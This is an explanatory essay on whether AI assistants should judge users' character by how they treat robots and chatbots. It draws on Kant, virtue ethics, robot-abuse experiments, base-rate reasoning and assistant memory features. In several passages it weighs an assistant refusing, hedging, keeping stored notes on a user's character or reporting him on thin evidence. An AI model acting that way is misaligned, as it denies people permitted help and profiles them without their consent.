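# Should AI assistants judge people's character by how they treat machines?

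## What the question is and what is needed to answer it

People insult chatbots, kick over delivery robots and occasionally torment AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for fun. An AI assistant (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that talks with or works for a user) may learn of such behaviour, either as its target or because the user mentions it. Should the assistant then conclude anything about that person's intentions or trustworthiness? People often draw such conclusions about each other, and many believe you can tell a lot about a dinner companion from how they treat the waiter. Unlike a waiter, though, a delivery robot almost certainly has no feelings to hurt, and the person kicking it usually knows that.

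Mistreatment of machines means insulting, tormenting or damaging a robot, chatbot or AI agent in ways that would be cruel towards a person or an animal. That covers a wide range of behaviour, as four cases show:

- A user asks the assistant to repair a spreadsheet. It fails for the third time, and he swears at it.
- A user mentions, while asking about something else, that he kicks delivery robots for fun.
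- A user asks the assistant to help him torment another AI agent, say by feeding it impossible orders and threatening it with deletion until its replies turn desperate.
- An engineer shoves a two-legged robot in the chest to see whether it keeps its balance.

The swearing user is the most familiar of these people. When Taco Bell put AI chatbots in some of its drive-throughs, videos of furious customers spread online, and one customer ordered 18,000 waters and briefly crashed the system. In *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?*, Boyd (2025) compares such anger to yelling at an office printer that keeps jamming, and is inclined to excuse it.

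People also kick robots. *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) describes a robot that was kicked twice, the second time toppling over at the entrance of a parking garage. The pair responsible eventually set it back on its wheels. It is hard to know how to interpret that, and anyone who saw only the kicks would probably think worse of them. In 2015, somebody in Philadelphia also decapitated hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands largely unharmed and gathered fans (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

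Unlike the kicker, the would-be tormentor wants the assistant's help, so the assistant has to respond to him even if it forms no opinion of him. The engineer's shove might look just like a kick on video, but hardly anyone would think worse of her for it, because they would take her purpose into account. An assistant usually knows a person's purpose only from what that person types.

### Three questions that run together

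In BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, a researcher recalls a man whose company had an internal chatbot for new employees. He had noticed that one person was repeatedly and disproportionately abusive to it, and he asked whether this was a matter for human resources. The researcher answered that nobody knows. Part of the difficulty is that the man was asking several questions at once.

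The first question is whether abusing a chatbot is evidence of a person's character, meaning their lasting dispositions, such as kindness or cruelty, rather than a mood or a single act. This is a factual question about whether people who abuse chatbots turn out to be cruel more often than people who don't, so the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

A character inference is a conclusion about someone's lasting dispositions or trustworthiness, based on what they did. Even real evidence for one may be too weak to use, or the observer may be badly placed to weigh it. A manager who sees an employee being rude to a machine can spend a month watching how they treat colleagues, but an assistant often has only a few lines of text. Some of the people who tell it that they kick robots are joking, writing fiction, or testing how it reacts.

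We also need to ask what the assistant may do if it reaches a conclusion about someone's character. Suppose the man who kicks delivery robots next asks how much sedative a large dog can safely take. The assistant could answer him as it would anyone else. It could answer more guardedly, which he may never notice. It could refuse, which he will notice, though he could still ask a vet. It could save a note that carries over into later chats about unrelated things, such as his tax return. Or it could report him to somebody. If the assistant is wrong about him, some of these responses would harm him far more than others, so a degree of suspicion that justifies an extra sentence about dosage might fall far short of justifying a report.

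It looks especially odd for an assistant to report a user for boasting about kicking robots when a company that pays to repair them is more lenient. Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) reports that the head of Serve Robotics, which makes delivery robots, treats kicks and joyrides as a natural consequence of sharing the pavement. Unless there is danger, the company neither calls the police nor tries to identify the culprit. The Philadelphia police told The Philadelphia Inquirer that vandals could face a charge of criminal mischief, but they were not investigating the city's two latest incidents.

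A conduct response, such as ending an abusive chat, is a reaction to what a person is doing now and requires no inference about his character. For example, an assistant can decline to help torment another agent because of what the request involves, and it would have the same reason to decline if a good person asked.

Profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, is at the other end. An assistant would be profiling if it stored a judgment of the robot kicker's kindness and consulted it later. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use the company's models to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. That rule applies to the people who use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and does not address what Claude may conclude, unprompted, about the person it is talking to.

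### Evidence, cause and wrong

People often confuse the claim that mistreating machines is evidence of character with the claims that cruelty to machines makes people crueller and that it wrongs the machine. The man with the abusive colleague might go to human resources on the basis of any of the three, but he would need different proof for each.

A man's treatment of robots might be evidence that he is cruel without having made him any worse, just as a limp is evidence of a bad knee even if it didn't cause the damage. Onlookers do treat such acts as evidence of character. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of how people react to robot abuse, participants discussing the less lifelike robot argued about property and whether it could feel. When the robot was humanoid, they discussed the abuser, and one suspected that anybody keen to mistreat a robot would probably be keen to mistreat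 people too. This shows that the inference comes naturally to people, but leaves open whether it is correct. Onlookers also differ in how they reason. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robot abuse and found that judgements about the abuser's character came from participants with less progressive moral outlooks, while the more progressive ones deliberated about the future.

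The causal claim is an old one. BBC Science Focus likens it to Immanuel Kant's view of animals, in which the objection to cruelty was never about protecting the animals themselves. Testing the claim would require following people over time and separating the effect of kicking robots from everything else in their lives, and the article acknowledges that research so far gives no solid answer. People are often good at keeping one part of their lives from affecting another, and most people who play *Grand Theft Auto* do not run over pedestrians in real life. The article also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that someone who spends most of their free time torturing robots is cultivating none of the traits that make for a good life. Her argument does not depend on the causal claim, since it holds even if no person ever suffers as a result.

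If the causal claim were true, and mistreating machines slowly corrupted people, that would be a good reason to stop children from kicking robots. But it would give us little reason to distrust an adult who recently kicked one, because a single kick would hardly have changed his character.

Whether mistreating a machine wrongs the machine itself depends on its moral status, that is, on whether harm to it matters for its own sake. Boyd sets out two ways to decide. One is to look for properties such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer, and Boyd sees no good reason to credit chatbots with either. The other, which Boyd takes from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, is to consider the relationship between person and machine, such as that of an elderly woman who treats her robot seal as a pet. The second way is hard to use for deciding how users in general should behave, because one person's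 attachment to a chatbot doesn't create an obligation for another person, who may feel only exasperation with it.

For judging character, though, whether the machine can feel matters less than what the person believes about it. Someone who torments an agent because he thinks it suffers, and enjoys that, has shown something ugly even if the agent feels nothing. He would have shown much less if he sincerely believed it was just software that couldn't feel, even if he was wrong. So we can ask what the robot kicker's behaviour reveals about him without first settling whether machines are conscious.

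### How much a sign can tell

Evidence varies in strength, and three terms from statistics help to measure it. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 pupils at a school have flu one winter morning (the numbers in this example are invented but plausible). The base rate is how common a trait or act is in the whole population, so the base rate of flu here is 2%. During assembly, 80% of the pupils with flu cough, as do 20% of the others, for reasons such as colds.

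The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears in people with a trait than in people without it. Here it is 80% divided by 20%, which is 4, so a cough is good evidence of flu.

Now suppose the head teacher sends home everyone who coughs, which is 16 of the 20 pupils with flu and 196 of the 980 without it. Those 196 are false positives, people wrongly marked as having the trait. Fewer than 8 in 100 of the 212 pupils sent home have flu. In general, multiplying the odds before seeing a sign by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it. In the school, the odds of flu start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and a cough raises them to 4 to 49.

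If 300 pupils had been ill that morning, the same policy would have sent home 240 with flu and 140 without, and the head teacher would have been right about most of those sent home, even though a cough would have been no stronger a sign of flu. Evidence can therefore support a claim without making it probably true. An assistant could be correct that people who kick robots are crueller than average and still be wrong about most of the robot kickers it meets if it judged them all to be cruel.

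If kind and cruel people swear at failing software equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the assistant learns nothing about a person's character from the swearing. The more common a behavior is among kind people, the lower the ratio's maximum. If half of all kind people do something, the ratio can be at most 2, because no more than 100% of cruel people can do it. This limit matters for insults to chatbots, which are not rare.

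Getting the numbers for machines is harder than for coughs, partly because the available counts tend to measure the wrong thing. According to an essay in The Bold Italic, vandalism was reported in about 1,600 of 80,000 robot deliveries in Berkeley, California, or 2%. Those incidents could be the work of 1,600 people or of a few dozen repeat offenders, and the figure doesn't show how any of them treat their neighbours.

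The inference also depends on how the act is described. In dissertation experiments reported by the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn, a researcher named Ouellette tested whether people would kick a robot because it seemed to deserve it (it malfunctioned or stood in the way) or because they would get $100 for it. To her surprise, the money was the stronger motive. As signs of character, a kick for $100 and a kick for fun have different likelihood ratios, and an average over both would mislead about each. The engineer's shove differs from both. An assistant that classed all three as "violent towards robots" would lose most of the information it had.

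### Why the question is now practical

The main assistants now remember users across conversations, so a judgment formed in one conversation could carry over to the next. According to a guide from Syracuse University, Anthropic gave all Claude users persistent memory in March 2026, and Claude is now building "a picture of who you are across conversations". In August 2026 the company combined Claude's chat memory with its memory in Cowork, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) describes as a desktop agent for multistep jobs. A remark in a casual chat can therefore now be part of the context Claude uses when it works on a task.

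Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, but users can read, edit or delete each item, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and politics unless the user opts in, and it never stores certain others, such as criminal history. Neither list includes bad temper or mistreatment of robots.

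ChatGPT's memory is harder to inspect. It can draw on past chats and, depending on plan and region, on files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the summary users can see may omit details, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still use context in limited ways for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Neither company describes keeping notes on whether a user is kind, but a system that remembers your projects and how your manager likes her updates could also remember that you were cruel to it in an earlier chat.

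Assistants now also take actions for people, and the more they can do, the more the user's intentions matter. A chatbot that misjudges a user writes him a worse paragraph, but an agent with access to his email and files could hold back halfway through a job. An agent that books a table or disputes a bill may also deal with another company's agent, so the would-be tormentor is a realistic case. His target might be a stranger's customer-service agent or another copy of the assistant he is asking for help.

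Three positions compete over what the assistant should make of people like him:

- Mistreating machines reveals character: someone who enjoys being cruel to a thing that moves or talks as if alive has a disposition that will probably reach people and animals too, and an assistant may reasonably be warier of him.
- Mistreating machines reveals little: people do it out of frustration, curiosity or play, knowing that the target is a machine, and it is a poor guide to how they treat anyone who can be hurt.
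- Assistants should answer conduct and leave character alone: an assistant should respond to what the user is doing or asking for now, and form no verdict on what kind of person he is.

Whether people's treatment of machines reveals their character or reveals little is a factual question that better data could in principle settle. The case for having assistants respond only to conduct is mostly about their proper role, so someone could accept it and still believe that people who kick robots are crueller than other people. But it would be harder to defend if assistants turned out to be very good at telling which of the people who kick robots are cruel.

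## The view that cruelty to machines reveals character

People who distrust anyone who kicks robots for fun are repeating, usually without knowing it, an argument Immanuel Kant made about dogs. In his eighteenth-century lectures on ethics, which survive in students' notes, Kant taught that people owe animals nothing directly, because animals lack self-consciousness and exist to serve human ends. Yet he also held that you could learn a great deal about a man from how he treated his dog. His argument is relevant to robots because most people now regard a delivery robot roughly as he regarded animals, as something you can't wrong.

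### Kant's argument

His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Animals behave in ways that resemble human behaviour. A dog that has served its master faithfully for years has done something like what a loyal servant does.
2. Treating the dog well because of that likeness is practice for treating people well, so the master should keep it when it is too old to work.
3. A man who shoots the dog once it stops being useful does it no wrong, since it cannot judge what he does. But he damages his own humanity, and anyone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". This is a claim about corruption: cruelty makes him worse.
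4. "We can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals." This is a claim about evidence: cruelty shows what he is like.

Kant never separates the claim that conduct shapes character from the claim that it reveals character, though each of his own examples supports only one of them. He reports that England kept butchers and doctors off juries because the sight of death had hardened them. If so, their work had corrupted them, but it was not a sign of a bad heart, since people don't become doctors because they enjoy death. He also tells of the philosopher Leibniz, who examined a tiny worm and then carefully put it back on its tree with its leaf. The story is evidence that Leibniz was already gentle.

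Kant's main illustration is a set of engravings by William Hogarth in which a boy torments animals, runs over a child with his cart as an adult, and finally commits murder. Kant takes this to show cruelty growing, but the same events would fit a boy who was vicious from the start. The engravings are also fiction, so they don't prove that people who are cruel to animals are more likely to be violent to people.

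Kant takes a person's purpose into account. He says researchers who experiment on living animals act cruelly but in a good cause, and he excuses them. He does not excuse cruelty for sport. The same distinction separates an engineer who shoves a robot to test it from someone who kicks one for fun.

*Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), a blog post defending the argument, says that a man's behaviour towards a dog tells us something about his behaviour towards people because he uses the same skills and habits with both. A man who sees no value in a dog's loyalty also leaves us wondering how much he values loyalty in his friends. If this is right, his treatment of the dog is a sample of how he treats others in general, and it can be informative even if it doesn't change him.

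### From dogs to Siri

Kant's argument about animals doesn't transfer easily to machines. It covered animal behaviour that resembled human behaviour and also came from the same principles. A dog's loyalty may well have something in common with a servant's, but a robot staggers after a kick because software is correcting its balance. For lifeless objects, Kant had a different rule that we shouldn't destroy things other people could use. Under that rule, kicking a delivery robot would reveal about as much about someone's character as breaking a park bench.

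People who apply Kant to robots therefore rely on how the machine appears to the person mistreating it. The Conversation (2019) describes an imaginary robot that struggles, tries to flee and appeals to bystanders for help when someone attacks it. Such a robot could arouse pity, or cruelty, in someone who knows that it feels nothing, just as we can pity a character in a novel without believing that she exists. A machine may not need to be so lifelike to have this effect. According to BBC Science Focus, people will treat even a randomly moving stick as though it were alive. When researchers told participants to "torture" Pleo, a robot dinosaur, many refused. If most people feel that reluctance, someone who goes ahead with relish either lacks it or enjoys overriding it.

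Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, has applied both of Kant's claims to robots. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) cites her academic work for the worry about corruption, which is that the way we treat robots will carry over to animals and people. Darling has also argued that robots may shape our behaviour more than films or games do, because they have bodies.

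According to *If humans bully robots there will be dire consequences* (Smith, 2019), Darling told CBC News in 2016 that research had found a relationship between people's tendency to empathise and how they treat a robot. In her best-known line, she said that a date who is nice to you but rude to the waiter is a red flag, and that perhaps you shouldn't go out again with someone who is "mean to Siri", Apple's voice assistant. She treats the meanness as evidence that your date was already unkind.

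How your date treats a waiter is a good test of character because your date has much less reason to charm the waiter than to charm you. People have even less reason to be polite to Siri, which can't complain or retaliate. But someone who snaps at Siri may be perfectly considerate wherever there are feelings to hurt.

### Vice without a victim

In virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, the question of what sort of person to be comes before the question of which acts are right. Philosophers in this tradition can criticise cruelty to machines without claiming that machines suffer or that the cruelty spreads beyond machines. Shannon Vallor's argument about people who spend most of their free time torturing robots belongs to this tradition. She recommends that we fill our time with activities that exercise admirable traits instead. Because her argument is about how people habitually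 live, it gives an assistant little reason to judge anyone by a single act.

Sparrow's argument can apply to a single act. Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography make people behave worse, and the two camps mostly scorn each other. Sparrow therefore thinks the debate about corruption is stuck, and he suggests asking what kind of person would mistreat a robot. Traits like cruelty consist partly of thoughts, feelings and fantasies, so people can display them without hurting anyone. On this view, someone who takes pleasure in "torturing" a robot is cruel because only a cruel person would enjoy it.

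In one of Sparrow's examples, a man flies into a rage at a lifelike robot dog and "kills" it with a baseball bat as it cowers and cries out. In another, a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always courteous to the white one, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. It is hard to believe that this has nothing to do with his attitude to black people. The example is persuasive because his courtesy to the white robot rules out innocent explanations, such as that he is careless with all machines or swears at any that fail.

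Sparrow holds that cruelty to a robot may reveal something about a person's character even if it has no implications for how that person will treat people or animals. Finding no link between the two would therefore not refute his argument, but an assistant deciding whether to trust someone needs to know what that person is likely to do. In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) raises the related difficulty that a good character that never had any consequences would seem to mean very little.

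The argument also assumes that the person enjoys the cruelty, which observers usually have to guess. A video of a man kicking a robot may not show whether he enjoys the kick or only his friends' laughter.

Sparrow does not think that kindness to robots counts in a person's favour. He sees nothing admirable in someone patting a robot dog every day, taking it for walks and speaking to it gently. He gives two reasons for treating kindness differently from cruelty. The first is that we regard a bungled murder as nearly as bad as a successful one, whereas a hopeless attempt to help makes us doubt that the person really meant to help. The second is that kindness requires practical wisdom, an understanding of how the world works, which includes knowing who can benefit from kindness. He makes an exception for people who understandably mistake the robot for a real animal.

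Coeckelbergh replies that vice requires knowledge too, since you can't set out to harm something unless you know how. He adds that if people are slower to praise kindness to robots than to condemn cruelty, perhaps they should praise kindness more. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald also argue for giving robots moral consideration because of what relationships with them offer people, but deny that robots have rights.

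Sparrow suspected that many people shared his intuitions but had not tested this with an experiment. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) did so in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They prepared 40 very short stories about people and robots, which they graded in ten steps from appalling to heroic. In one of the worst, a man knocks his robot assistant down and kicks it out of the door into the rain. In one of the best, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken-off arm. Each of 146 adults in the United States read four stories from the same step. They rated the virtues of the person in each story with a 24-item questionnaire, then rated how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was.

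Bad behaviour lowered the ratings of character about as much as equally good behaviour raised them. If people shared Sparrow's intuitions, it would have lowered them more. On a scale from 1 to 10, the published scores average about 3.1 for the people in the worst stories and about 7.9 for those in the best, which are equally far from the midpoint. When the researchers fitted curves to the relationship between the ratings of behaviour and of character, a symmetrical curve fitted best. They concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

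That conclusion rests on shaky measurements. Answers to the three questions about the behaviour were barely consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.29, and researchers usually want it above 0.7. The best-fitting curve was a cubic, and every cubic is symmetrical about some point, which need not be the neutral middle of the scale. Many of the stories also involve harm or help to people. In one, a man deletes a factory robot's safety limits and a worker gets hurt, so readers may think badly of him only because of the worker's injury. The result counts against Sparrow's guess about how widely people share his intuitions, but it is far from conclusive.

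An assistant would have a practical reason to treat cruelty and kindness differently. Manipulators can easily say "please", so an assistant that gave polite users extra trust would be easy to fool. People rarely fake cruelty to a chatbot, because few want to seem worse than they are.

### How onlookers judge

Outside philosophy, people readily judge character from acts that do comparatively little harm. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, told 68 students about two men who had each just learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. The students thought beating the woman was more immoral, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. They saw him as more sadistic, for example, and less likely to have normal human feelings.

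The same thing happened when 273 adults each judged either the act or the character of only one of the men. On scales from 0 to 100, where higher meant worse, beating the woman scored 80 as an act and beating the cat scored 73, but the man who beat the cat scored 61 for character and the man who beat his girlfriend scored 51. The students in the earlier experiment had also thought cat-beating was rarer, but that did not explain their judgements.

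This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge character by how people treat robots. If an act can seem less wrong and yet more revealing, then an act that hurts nobody might still seem very revealing. But the cat could suffer and a robot can't, so the finding may not extend to robots.

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, used a spoof video to compare how people judge abuse of a robot and of a human. An effects studio had filmed a group tormenting an actor with kicks, insults, a hockey stick and eventually a gun, then replaced the actor with a computer-generated robot. The researchers cut each version into 16 matching clips, 14 of abuse and 2 of the victim fighting back, and showed participants either the human or the robot version. After excluding people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic, they had 127 participants. On a scale from 1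 (forbidden) to 7 (required), abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53, a difference that could be due to chance.

One explanation is that people were condemning the bullies' character, so it hardly mattered who the victim was. Bartneck and Keijsers consider this but think it more likely that participants saw the robot as humanlike, because they did distinguish between the victims when the victims fought back. Participants rated the human's retaliation at 3.74 and the robot's identical retaliation at only 2.99. Nobody had told them that the robot couldn't feel pain, so they may have been judging what they took to be cruelty to something that could suffer. They also rated only the behaviour, so the study didn't directly measure what they thought of the bullies as people.

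Yang and colleagues' participants brought up character without being asked about it. Each watched a 35-second video. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the others, people laughed at, kicked and shoved either a two-legged robot or a humanoid. Self-reported anger averaged 3.0 for the spider and just over 4 for each of the others. Some people who had seen the spider wondered how many legs it could lose and still move. Some who had seen the more humanlike robots commented on the people in the video, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Yang and colleagues associate such reasoning with less progressive participants, but the more progressive ones also condemned the abusers' character, often in stronger terms.

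These findings make sense if pity keeps most people from tormenting machines. The more a machine resembles a person, the more pity someone has to lack or ignore to torment it, so kicking a humanoid would reflect worse on his character than kicking a box on wheels. But the laughter in two of the videos could itself have turned viewers against the people in them. We also don't know how many participants condemned the abusers' character, because the researchers report themes and quotations without counting them. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* can't independently confirm the findings, because its 201 participants were apparently the same people. They had the same average age and the same numbers of men and women.

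### Are the onlookers right?

The main objection to using these studies is that they measure how readily people judge character, but not how accurately. None of the researchers checked how people who tear legs off robots treat their families. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how informative people believed an act to be and had no standard for how informative it really was.

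The researchers' own result gives some grounds for suspicion. The man who beats his girlfriend has already been violent to a person, so his record surely suggests more danger to people than the other man's does. Participants still thought the other man had the worse character. They may have been right about his lack of empathy, but an assistant that used their ranking to decide whom to trust could easily go wrong. The researchers also note that East Asians take a person's situation into account more than Westerners do, so how much an act seems to reveal about character depends partly on the observer's culture.

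One reply is that people probably wouldn't have kept judging character from small acts if it were useless. Knowing in advance who will cooperate and who will cheat is valuable, as Tannenbaum and colleagues point out, so it makes sense to look for clues. But people developed this habit among others who could suffer, and it might mislead us when the target is a machine, just as we feel sorry for a robot that only looks distressed.

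A better reply is that most mistreatment of machines, such as a kick or an insult, tells us little by itself, but seeking out a machine's signs of distress and enjoying them does reveal character. This description fits the would-be tormentor of another AI agent well, but not the user who swears. Frustration doesn't explain enjoying a machine's distress if the machine has done nothing to annoy the person, and neither does money or the wish to test a product. If enjoying apparent suffering draws on the same disposition as enjoying real suffering, it should be more common among people who are cruel to others.

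This narrower claim is quite plausible and is the most defensible form of the view. But it depends on a condition, and arguments about dogs or waiters can't establish whether that condition is met. Someone might enjoy a machine's display of distress only because he knows it is a display.

### What the view would have an assistant do

An assistant that accepted the narrower claim would not think worse of the swearing user or the engineer. It would be slightly warier of the man who says he kicks delivery robots for fun, but would act on that wariness only where his intentions mattered. It would help with his tax return as usual. If he asked how much sedative a large dog can safely take, it might ask why the dog needed it, which it would not ask most people.

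The assistant would be even warier of the man who wants to torment another agent, and it would stay wary after that request. Suppose it declines to write threats to the other agent, and he then asks for help with a message to his ex-girlfriend. The assistant would read the new request more carefully than usual, looking for signs that he meant to frighten her.

Some roboticists, including Strait and colleagues, have advised that robots keep models of the people they meet, which would let a robot's judgement of someone, and any wariness, last from one encounter to the next. Kant would probably have been uneasy about this. He taught in the same lectures that we may form opinions of other people's conduct, but that nobody can judge "the inner core of morality" and that we should never condemn or acquit anyone. He also despised spying, and thought that a decent man left alone with someone else's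 open letter would not read it. An assistant that followed Kant would take notice when a user boasted of kicking robots, but it would not search the user's old chats and emails for more evidence.

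## The view that mistreating machines reveals little

People who think that mistreating machines reveals little claim that kind people do it about as often as cruel people, for reasons that have little to do with kindness. An assistant that hears about someone kicking or insulting a machine therefore learns almost nothing about that person's character. People who hold this view can still consider the behaviour childish, or expensive for whoever owns the robot.

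### Nobody to hurt

Cruelty ordinarily involves wanting someone to suffer, or not caring that they do. A man who beats a dog knows that it hurts and carries on, but a man who kicks a delivery robot, thinking of it as a box on wheels, doesn't believe there is any pain to disregard. His kick might show carelessness with other people's property rather than cruelty.

In a 2018 paper, *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue against reasoning from dogs to robots. They accept that robots and animals have some things in common. But an animal can suffer and a robot can't, so they think the comparison misleads us about how our treatment of humanoid robots affects our treatment of each other. If they are right, we could infer little about someone who kicks a robot, even if it were proven that people who are cruel to animals are more likely to be violent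 to people. That link might hold only because hurting an animal takes a willingness to cause pain, which kicking a robot doesn't show.

Violent video games offer a rough test of this view, since players spend hours shooting and stabbing lifelike characters, knowing that nobody is harmed. In 2019 the psychologists Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they had been playing, and used official age ratings to judge how violent the games were. They also asked a parent or carer how aggressive each teenager had been over the past month. They had fixed their analysis in advance, which matters because researchers in this field can often find or lose an effect by choosing what to count. According to the parents and carers, the teenagers who played violent games were no more aggressive than the others.

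Most of the debate over violent games is about whether they make players more aggressive. This result also bears on whether playing them is a sign of aggression, because if aggressive teenagers liked violent games more, a link would have shown up even if the games did no harm.

Studies that follow young people over time find a tiny link between playing aggressive games and behaving aggressively. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson pooled 28 samples in 2020, covering about 21,000 young people, and found a correlation of 0.059 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If young people were split into those who play more and those who play less, a correlation of that size would put about 52% of the first group in the more aggressive half of the population, compared with 50% by chance. Two years earlier, Anna Prescott and colleagues had pooled 24 studies, found a correlation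 of roughly 0.08 after adjusting for other influences, and concluded that games do make players somewhat more aggressive. The two teams disagree about whether the effect is real, but an assistant could infer little about a person from either correlation.

Games are an imperfect stand-in for robots. Designers put enemies in a game for players to shoot, and players usually can't win without shooting them, whereas nobody invites passers-by to kick a delivery robot. A closer parallel is the player of *The Sims*, a game about running a household, who removes the ladder from the swimming pool and watches a character drown. The game doesn't require this, and the only reward is seeing it happen. But it is a very old joke among players, and it would be odd to stop trusting someone with a pet because of it.

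A better reply is that many people aren't sure that chatbots feel nothing. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for a 2024 paper, and a majority thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has conscious experience. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 Americans, 27% agreed that it is fine to be rude to AI because it has no feelings, while 48% said that AI deserves politeness. Someone who half believes that a chatbot is bothered by mistreatment can't fully excuse himself by saying that it's only software. An assistant usually won't know what a user believes, although a user who says he wants to make a chatbot suffer probably believes that it can.

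### What almost everybody will do

If everyone does something, doing it doesn't show whether a person is cruel or kind. Striking evidence that mistreating robots might be this common comes from a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that.

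Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the actor who pretended to receive electric shocks. The participants were 20 students and employees of a Dutch technical university. The robot could show emotions on its face, and its arms shook harder as the voltage rose. It also protested in a synthetic voice, saying things like "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on. All 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, where the victim was close by. In an earlier study by Mel Slater and colleagues, which used a virtual reality character as the victim, 17 of the 23 participants who could see her (74%) gave every shock.

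That gives a likelihood ratio of 1, although 20 people is a small group and could easily have missed a few who would refuse.

Bartneck and Hu then wondered whether participants would have gone further if they could, and told 25 students to kill a robot with a hammer. The robot was a cheap crawling toy that followed a torch beam. Each student played with it for three minutes, then a computer announced that it had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed over the hammer and said the robot had to die before it passed on its genes. All 25 robots were damaged, and 17 had at least one piece broken off or worse. Some of the robots had badly adjusted sensors that made them worse at finding the light. These "stupid" robots took three times as many blows as the "smart" ones.

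Bartneck and Hu explain why the students' hammer blows should not be read as a measure of malice. A single hard stroke that did a lot of damage might have been a mercy killing, and a long series of taps might have come from someone trying to break the robot as little as possible. Some students also seemed unused to handling a hammer.

The students' laughter is even easier to misread. Almost all the students in the few usable videos giggled or laughed towards the end. Yet several said afterwards that they had disliked smashing the robot, and one protested, "This is inhumane!" Bartneck and Hu think that the laughter relieved the strain of an awkward situation, as it had for some of Milgram's participants. Someone who saw only the video of a student laughing while smashing a small robot would probably have thought worse of that student.

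But these students had an experimenter standing over them and insisting, so the experiments show what people will do to a robot under pressure. A man who kicks delivery robots for fun is under no such pressure. Even when instructed, many people refused to "torture" the robot dinosaur Pleo. The experiments therefore support the narrower point that an assistant should ask who wanted the mistreatment before drawing any conclusion.

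People insult chatbots without anyone telling them to. The analytics company Searchable found that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, according to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*. Of every 10,000 words Americans sent to the chatbots, 19.1 were derogatory. The company analysed 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал).

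Other surveys got very different results. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that nearly 70% of users in a survey by Tidio, a customer-service software company, admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration. In Germany, only 6% of 1,005 respondents told the trade association Bitkom that they had insulted their AI bot, according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. Part of the gap must come from what each survey counted. Searchable looked at what people typed, while the other two relied on what people admitted, and people can swear at a chatbot without considering it an insult.

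The argument depends heavily on which figure is closest to the truth. If a third of kind people swear at chatbots, swearing can be at most three times as common among cruel people. If 70% of kind people do it, the limit is about 1.4 times, and an assistant should ignore the swearing. If 6% do, the limit is nearly 17 times, so an insult could be strong evidence of cruelty. But it might not be, since an act can be rare and have nothing to do with cruelty.

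### Testers, tips and bad tempers

Someone might threaten an AI agent with deletion to torment it, but people also make such threats for reasons that don't suggest cruelty. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) made similar threats about 22,800 times to learn how tone affects the accuracy and length of models' answers. They put 570 multiple-choice questions to each of four models ten times, with a warning that after a wrong answer the model's environment would be "wiped and permanently terminated". They also asked the same questions after an insult, a curt order and several grades of politeness.

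Ordinary users may also think that rudeness gets results, and some evidence supports them. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote five versions of each of 50 questions on subjects such as mathematics and history, from very polite ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to very rude ("Hey gofer, figure this out"). Over ten runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o model averaged 84.8% on the very rude versions and 80.8% on the very polite ones, a difference of two questions in 50.

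Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report that GPT-4o scored 82.6% on the very rude versions of the 50 questions and 82.2% on the very polite ones. On 570 questions from a standard benchmark, the scores were 81.2% and 81.0%. Rudeness seemed to lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which answered 67.0% of the benchmark questions correctly with very rude prompts and 72.6% with very polite ones.

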